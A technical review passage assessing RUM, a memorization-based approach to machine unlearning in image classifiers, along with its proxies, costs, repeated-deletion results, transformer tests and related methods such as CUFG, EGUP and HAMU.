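The clear gaps between the three groups made the forget set unusually easy to split. The groups were also equal in size, whereas a real request would contain far more easy images than hard ones. The difference in group sizes probably matters more than the clear gaps.

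One CIFAR-10 forget set from the entanglement tests had an average memorization score of only 0.08. The model's ToW on it was 0.944 before any unlearning, and the best algorithm, Fine-tune, reached 0.952. Since unlearning had so little room to improve the score, splitting the forget set could hardly have helped much. Zhao and colleagues report no RUM run on a random forget set, so the size of the benefit on ordinary requests is unknown.

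Zhao and colleagues intended the experiment as a demonstration. They describe RUM as an "analysis framework" for finding new problems to work on. A forget set with clean groups is a reasonable way to find out whether difficulty matters at all, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a company would gain from RUM.

### Does ToW hide differences between images?

Because ToW compares averages, it can miss cases where the unlearned and retrained models have the same accuracy but get different images right. Zhao and colleagues address this by counting the images on which the two models disagree. For most algorithms, this count rose with memorization as ToW fell.

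The check is weaker than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues report that, for the most memorized forget set, the untouched and retrained models disagree on 7.3% of images. But the untouched model labels all 3,000 images in that set correctly and the retrained model only 23.4% of them, so the two must disagree on at least three-quarters of the set. The percentage can be as low as 7.3% only if the count includes many thousands of other images, which dilute the disagreement on the forget set. Zhao and colleagues also made this count only for the difficulty tests, not for RUM.

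### Stronger attacks

The membership inference attack in the RUM experiments uses a single classifier that applies the same rule to every image. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this a population attack and argue that it makes unlearning look more private than it is. Eleni Triantafillou, one of RUM's inventors, co-wrote that paper.

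Their alternative adapts the per-image attack that Carlini and colleagues used to study the onion effect. It compares the model's confidence on an image with the confidence of many models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and of many that never trained on it. This catches cases that a single rule for all images misses, since 90% confidence may be normal for one image and a sign of training for another.

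To compare the two kinds of attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. Against SCRUB and L1-sparse, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The per-image attack beat guessing by two to three times as much. The population attack was the strongest of several they tried, including the type Zhao and colleagues used.

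A small MIA gap in the RUM experiments is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe. The gap may still be good enough for ranking methods, because Hayes and colleagues found that the unlearning algorithms ranked similarly under both attacks. But they didn't test RUM, and a ranking of different algorithms may not carry over to staged and unstaged versions of the same algorithm.

They also found that models unlearn different examples at different rates, so a single stopping point leaves some examples under-unlearned and pushes others so far that they stand out. This supports RUM's central idea of treating examples differently. But when they tried it with a language model, leaving each text out of further unlearning once the model's probability for it had fallen far enough, many of those probabilities kept falling because unlearning the other texts affected them too. The attack was still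 right more than 75% of the time. Easy and hard examples may therefore be difficult to handle separately inside one network, even with careful sorting.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for splitting in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They call the kind of attack used for RUM the "most naive approach", so they built a stronger per-image attack and tested it on CIFAR-10 images that models memorize heavily. The attack was right 54.5% of the time when they unlearned these images alone with SCRUB, and 68.3% when they unlearned them together with an equal number of easy images. The increase was only two to four points for L1-sparse, NegGrad+ and a related gradient-ascent method.

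Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging is responsible. These algorithms update the model using the average over a small batch of images, so when most of a batch needs little change, the update may be too small for the hard images. RUM avoids such batches by unlearning hard images in a separate step. The experiment didn't test RUM, though. Its mixed forget set was also twice as large as the other one, the figures come from a single training and unlearning run, and for NegGrad+ the share of images the attack identified at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 21% to 18.5%.

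The same experiments show that forget accuracy can be a poor guide to privacy. On the mixed set, SCRUB and the gradient-ascent method missed the retrained model's forget accuracy by 7.5 and 7.75 points. These gaps would have lowered their ToW scores about equally, but at a 1% false alarm rate, the attack identified 8.5% of the memorized images after SCRUB and 22.8% after gradient ascent.

Naderloui and colleagues also tested heavily memorized images that nobody had asked to remove. A retrained model labelled 96.2% of them correctly, but the four unlearning methods averaged only 64.7%, despite scoring between 94% and 98% on the whole retain set. For retained images, ToW uses only the overall accuracy. In the RUM experiments, refinement-only SalUn lost 3.5 points of retain accuracy on CIFAR-10, or nearly 1,500 of the 42,000 retained images. If the same pattern holds, much of that loss would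 fall on rare and unusual images, which the model can't relearn from similar ones.

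## Computing cost, repeated deletions and later work

RUM needs a memorization score for every image in the forget set, and computing exact scores takes far longer than the retraining RUM is meant to avoid. Training models with and without each of 45,000 images is impractical, so Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores by training many models on different subsets of the data and comparing, for each image, the models trained on it with those that weren't.

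Zhao and Triantafillou give the computing time of several memorization proxies as a percentage of the time for exact scores and of the time for one retraining. These percentages imply that computing exact memorization scores takes as long as about 950 retrainings on CIFAR-10, or nearly five days, and about 3,300 retrainings on CIFAR-100, or nearly eight months. A company could reuse the scores for later requests, but at the running times below, it would need roughly 3,700 requests on CIFAR-100 before RUM had saved as much time as the scores took.

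### Two memorization proxies

The confidence proxy measures how early a model learns an image. After each pass through the training data, it records the probability that the model gives to the image's label, then averages these probabilities over all $T$ passes:

$$c_i = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence score of image $i$ and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to its label after pass $t$. A typical cat picture gets a high probability within a few passes, so its average is high. A cat mislabelled "truck" gets one only late in training, once the model has memorized it, so its average is low. High confidence therefore goes with low memorization. The rank correlation between the two is −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

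A company that didn't record confidence during the original training would have to train the model again to get it.

Holdout retraining works on a finished model. It takes these steps:

1. Record the model's output probabilities for each training image.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on images it hasn't seen, which in these experiments were the test images.
3. Record the copy's probabilities for the same training images.
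4. Measure how far each image's probabilities moved, using the symmetric KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The model's answers on typical images should change little, because the new images support the same patterns. Large changes suggest unusual images. The correlation with memorization is weaker, at 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, but the calculation takes 209 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 509 for confidence. Another proxy, based on how sharply the model's error curves around each image, takes about twice as long as retraining, so it saves no time.

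Zhao and Triantafillou tested RUM with three proxies: confidence, holdout retraining and the share of passes in which the model labels the image correctly. They used four base algorithms on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Refinement-only RUM had a higher average ToW than the vanilla run in all 36 comparisons. For ToW-MIA, the published figures show four exceptions, all with Fine-tune or SalUn.

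Holdout retraining often gave the best scores on CIFAR-10 despite its weaker correlation. RUM with SalUn, for example, scored 0.956 using holdout retraining and 0.859 using confidence. Zhao and Triantafillou suggest that exposure to the test images helps holdout retraining identify unusual ones. But they also used each proxy to choose which 3,000 images to forget, and the resulting sets differed in difficulty. The retrained model correctly labelled 62.9% of the holdout-retraining set and only 50.4% of the confidence set. These results therefore can't show which proxy would best sort the same deletion request, or how much worse RUM would perform with a proxy than with exact scores.

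These results also cast doubt on the one comparison in the 2024 RUM paper in which RUM did worse, an appendix test of SalUn with a proxy. SalUn scored 0.859 in the vanilla run and 0.737 with RUM. Zhao and Triantafillou print the same two scores for the confidence proxy on CIFAR-10, with matching accuracies and attack results, but they give 0.737 for the vanilla run and 0.859 for RUM. Their labels are more plausible, because the membership inference attack placed 95% of the forget set outside the training data in the run that they call vanilla, and vanilla SalUn had similar results with the other two proxies. The 2024 appendix probably has the rows in the wrong order. The same mistake may explain why a random split beat the vanilla run for Fine-tune in that appendix, since the "shuffle" score of 0.829 reappears as the vanilla score in the later paper.

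### Running times

Zhao and Triantafillou also timed each run. The table gives the times in seconds for NegGrad+ on forget sets chosen by confidence. The RUM column doesn't include the time taken to compute the proxy.

| | Vanilla | Refinement-only RUM | Confidence proxy | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 168 | 376 | 73 | 427 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 370 | 774 | 509 | 6,255 |
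| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 488 | 843 | not reported | 5,127 |

On CIFAR-100, RUM takes about twice as long as the vanilla run but only an eighth as long as retraining, or about a fifth as long when the proxy is included. On CIFAR-10, RUM is only 51 seconds faster than retraining, and with the proxy it takes about 450 seconds, which is longer than retraining. Later requests could reuse the proxy values, but the saving would still be small. RUM saves more time with SalUn, taking 234 seconds.

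The difference between the datasets comes largely from the length of the original training. ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes, and RUM with NegGrad+ makes 15, five for each subset. ResNet-50 trains on CIFAR-100 for 150 passes. RUM should therefore save the most time on models that take long to train.

These times exclude the search for good settings, which relied on a retrained model in the 2024 experiments. RUM's extra running time also complicates the comparison with vanilla unlearning. The shuffle runs take as long as RUM, but Zhao and Triantafillou report no vanilla run with twice as many passes, which a company with the same amount of time would try.

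### Repeated deletions

Deletion requests keep arriving, and each one changes the data left for the next. Zhao and Triantafillou tested repeated deletion particularly because of the privacy onion effect, in which removing outliers can change how strongly a model memorizes the remaining images. They ran NegGrad+ for five rounds, both with and without RUM. In each round they recomputed the holdout-retraining values and removed another 3,000 images, again 1,000 each from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking.

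On CIFAR-10, RUM's ToW barely changed, from 0.901 in the first round to 0.893 in the fifth, but the vanilla score rose from 0.771 to 0.890, almost eliminating RUM's advantage. On Tiny-ImageNet, RUM's ToW-MIA rose from 0.692 to 0.776 in the second round but fell to 0.576 by the fifth, below the vanilla run's 0.672.

Zhao and Triantafillou attribute this to the loss of highly memorized images. Five rounds removed 15,000 images, a third of the CIFAR-10 training set, including 5,000 from the top of the ranking. As those images ran out, the subsets became more alike, and separating them helped less. They tracked the change with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which here shows how unevenly the proxy values are spread over the images. In the RUM runs on Tiny-ImageNet, it fell from 0.629 to 0.365.

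This explains why the advantage shrank, but not why RUM fell behind. One possible reason is that sorting very similar images amounts to splitting them at random, which usually made results worse in the shuffle runs. Errors may also have built up, since RUM unlearns three times per round.

In their 2026 study of Vision Transformers, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou found much less decline, but their test was far milder. They removed 600 images in each of five rounds, 200 from each part of the ranking, which left most of the highly memorized images in place. On CIFAR-100, ToW for the ViT-Small network fell from 0.891 to 0.851, within the first round's error margin, and on CIFAR-10 it rose slightly. In a ten-round test on CIFAR-100, the same network's ToW fell only from 0.947 to 0.923.

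The smaller number of deletions is closer to ordinary use, as Zhao and Triantafillou had argued when they called their own test unusually severe. But the 2026 test has no vanilla runs for comparison, so it can show that RUM remains stable over several rounds but not that it remains better than the alternative. The studies also use different networks and datasets, so the number of deletions may not be the only reason their results differ.

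### Vision Transformers

The 2024 experiments used convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbouring areas. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou later tested three kinds of Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. ViT relates every patch to every other, Swin works within local windows that shift between layers, and DINOv2 resembles ViT but learns its first features from unlabelled images. All the networks had already been trained on other images.

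The main comparison removes 3,000 CIFAR-100 images chosen by holdout retraining. LetheViT, the last method in the table, is an unlearning algorithm made for Vision Transformers.

| ToW, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Small vanilla | ViT-Small RUM | Swin-Tiny vanilla | Swin-Tiny RUM | DINOv2-Small vanilla | DINOv2-Small RUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.796 | 0.846 |
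| NegGrad+ | 0.888 | 0.931 | 0.851 | 0.975 | 0.827 | 0.937 |
| SalUn | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.831 |
| LetheViT | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.784 |

RUM raised ToW in all 12 comparisons and ToW-MIA in 11. The exception was NegGrad+ on ViT-Small, where ToW-MIA fell from 0.845 to 0.838. The largest gain, for NegGrad+ on Swin-Tiny, is well outside the error margins, but many of the smaller gains are not. This is good evidence that splitting by difficulty works beyond convolutional networks. It is weaker than the 2024 evidence in one respect, because the study has no shuffle runs to separate the effect of sorting from that of extra training.

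The best base algorithm depends on the network and the measure. On Swin-Tiny, NegGrad+ had the highest ToW and ToW-MIA. On ViT-Small, it had the highest ToW, but Fine-tune had the highest ToW-MIA, at 0.889. Anyone using full RUM would therefore have to work out which algorithm suits each subset for every new network. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou didn't test such a mixture of algorithms.

Earlier training on other images can also leave little to unlearn. On CIFAR-10, with forget sets chosen by confidence, a retrained ViT-Small still labelled 94% of the forget set correctly, compared with 50% for ResNet-18. ViT-Small already had a ToW of 0.940 before unlearning, and RUM with Fine-tune lowered it to 0.934. ViT-Small's advantage largely disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the retrained networks had similar forget accuracy.

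Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou say that NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100 performs better with Swin-Tiny, which has a ToW of 0.975, than with the ResNet baseline, which they list at 0.866. However, the 2024 proxy paper gives 0.966 for the same ResNet, algorithm and proxy, and its published accuracies support that figure. If 0.966 is correct, Swin-Tiny improves on the ResNet by only 0.009.

Zhao and colleagues also ran RUM on larger networks with 50,000 ImageNet images. NegGrad+ scored between 0.819 and 0.842 on a version of ToW that combines retain and test accuracy in one term. But they report no vanilla runs, so the test shows that RUM can run at this scale but not whether it helps.

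### Curriculum unlearning

In *CUFG*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also unlearn easy examples before hard ones. They call this curriculum unlearning, after a training method that starts with easy examples. They say they are introducing the concept "for the first time", although RUM had used a low-to-high order the year before. They cite the RUM paper only in a remark on how much computation retraining takes, and don't compare their method with RUM.

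CUFG sorts the forget set by the trained model's confidence and divides it into subsets. For each subset, it fine-tunes the model on the retain set while checking the direction of every update. If an update is too close to the direction that would improve the model's fit to the forget subset, CUFG combines it with a step in the opposite direction. Unlike RUM, it divides a fixed number of passes among the subsets, so the curriculum doesn't add training.

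Miao and colleagues also ran the method without the curriculum, a useful test of splitting. They averaged the difference from the retrained model across forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership inference attack. The curriculum reduced this average from 2.38 to 2.18 percentage points when they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, and from 5.25 to 5.11 when they removed half the data.

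The 2024 RUM experiments had no random forget sets, so the CUFG results are some of the closest evidence on how much splitting might help with ordinary requests. The benefit is small and could be due to chance, since the figures have no error margins. RUM might do better, because CUFG uses a different base algorithm and measure of difficulty.

### Testing the difficulty levels again

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, adopted RUM's account of what makes unlearning difficult but not its procedure. They built separate forget sets with high, medium and low memorization and used them to test sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the error. Adding it to existing unlearning algorithms usually improved their average scores.

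Their ImageNet results support the difficulty ranking on a much larger dataset. A method close to NegGrad+ scored 0.788 on the most memorized images, 0.842 on the middle group and 0.885 on the least memorized. SalUn's scores rose more steeply across the same groups, from 0.450 to 0.718 to 0.950.

The results on CIFAR-100 were less orderly. SCRUB scored 0.584 on the most memorized images and only 0.127 on the least memorized, which should have been the easiest. With a sharpness-aware method, its score on the least memorized images rose to 0.976, so the low score was probably due to the settings rather than the images. Even so, an unlearning algorithm can damage a model even when the images to be forgotten are not highly memorized.

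These scores aren't directly comparable with RUM's, because Tang and Khanna changed ToW to use signed differences. They didn't want to penalise a model whose test accuracy exceeds the retrained model's. But the change also rewards a model for getting more of the forget set wrong than the retrained model does, which the original ToW penalises.

Tang and Khanna also propose Sharp MinMax, which divides the model's weights into two parts. It trains one part on the retain set with the sharpness-aware method and deliberately overfits the other to the forget set, so that the forgetting applies to those particular images. On the most memorized ImageNet images, it scored up to 0.867 from the same starting model that gave 0.788 above. RUM handles easy and hard images in separate steps that all change the same network, whereas Sharp MinMax tries to use different weights for forgetting and retention.

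### Language models and a different idea of difficulty

Two of RUM's inventors, Barbulescu and Peter Triantafillou, had already used the memorization of text sequences to guide unlearning in language models. The most direct criticism of RUM also comes from language-model research. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that memorization scores take too much computation, that RUM ignores how a sample's representation changes during unlearning, and that its experiments cover only ResNet image classifiers.

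The memorization proxies largely answer the objection about computation, at least for image classifiers. The claim about ResNets wasn't quite right even for the 2024 paper, which included VGG-16, but none of those experiments used a language model. The objection about changes during unlearning is stronger, because RUM fixes its subsets before the first step, while each update can affect examples RUM hasn't reached yet. Liu and colleagues found that as they unlearned some texts, the model's error rose on others they hadn't yet unlearned.

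Their method, EGUP, gives each text its own weight instead of placing it in a group. It compares the text's average internal representation with that of the retain set and recalculates the weight as the model changes. Texts that are less like the retained data get more weight, because a retrained model would probably still do well on the similar ones. The paper's abstract mistakenly states the opposite. EGUP also measures how far each text's representation moves between updates. To limit overforgetting, it uses another language model to predict how a model that had never seen the text would answer.

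Liu and colleagues tested EGUP on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When they removed 5% of the authors from the small language model Phi-1.5, EGUP raised the forget quality of one existing method from 0.088 to 0.793, where 1 is the retrained model's score. When they applied EGUP to three other existing methods in the same test, forget quality stayed close to zero. They mainly compared EGUP with ordinary unlearning and two other weighting methods, so this comparison doesn't show whether EGUP would beat RUM.

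*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces HAMU, an algorithm that also adjusts the unlearning as it proceeds. HAMU compares the direction that would improve the model on the forget data with the direction that would improve it on the retain data. The more closely the two agree, the harder it is to worsen the model on the forget data without also worsening it on the retain data. HAMU uses this measure at every update to reach a specified amount of forgetting with the least harm to performance on the retain data, and it warns the user when further harm is unavoidable.

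By this measure, data that resemble the retain set are the hardest to unlearn, whereas RUM usually treats typical images as the easiest. The two methods have different targets. *How Hard Can It Be?* says that a model trained on several copies of an image cannot forget just one. For RUM, that request needs almost no work, because a model retrained without that copy would still learn the image from the others.
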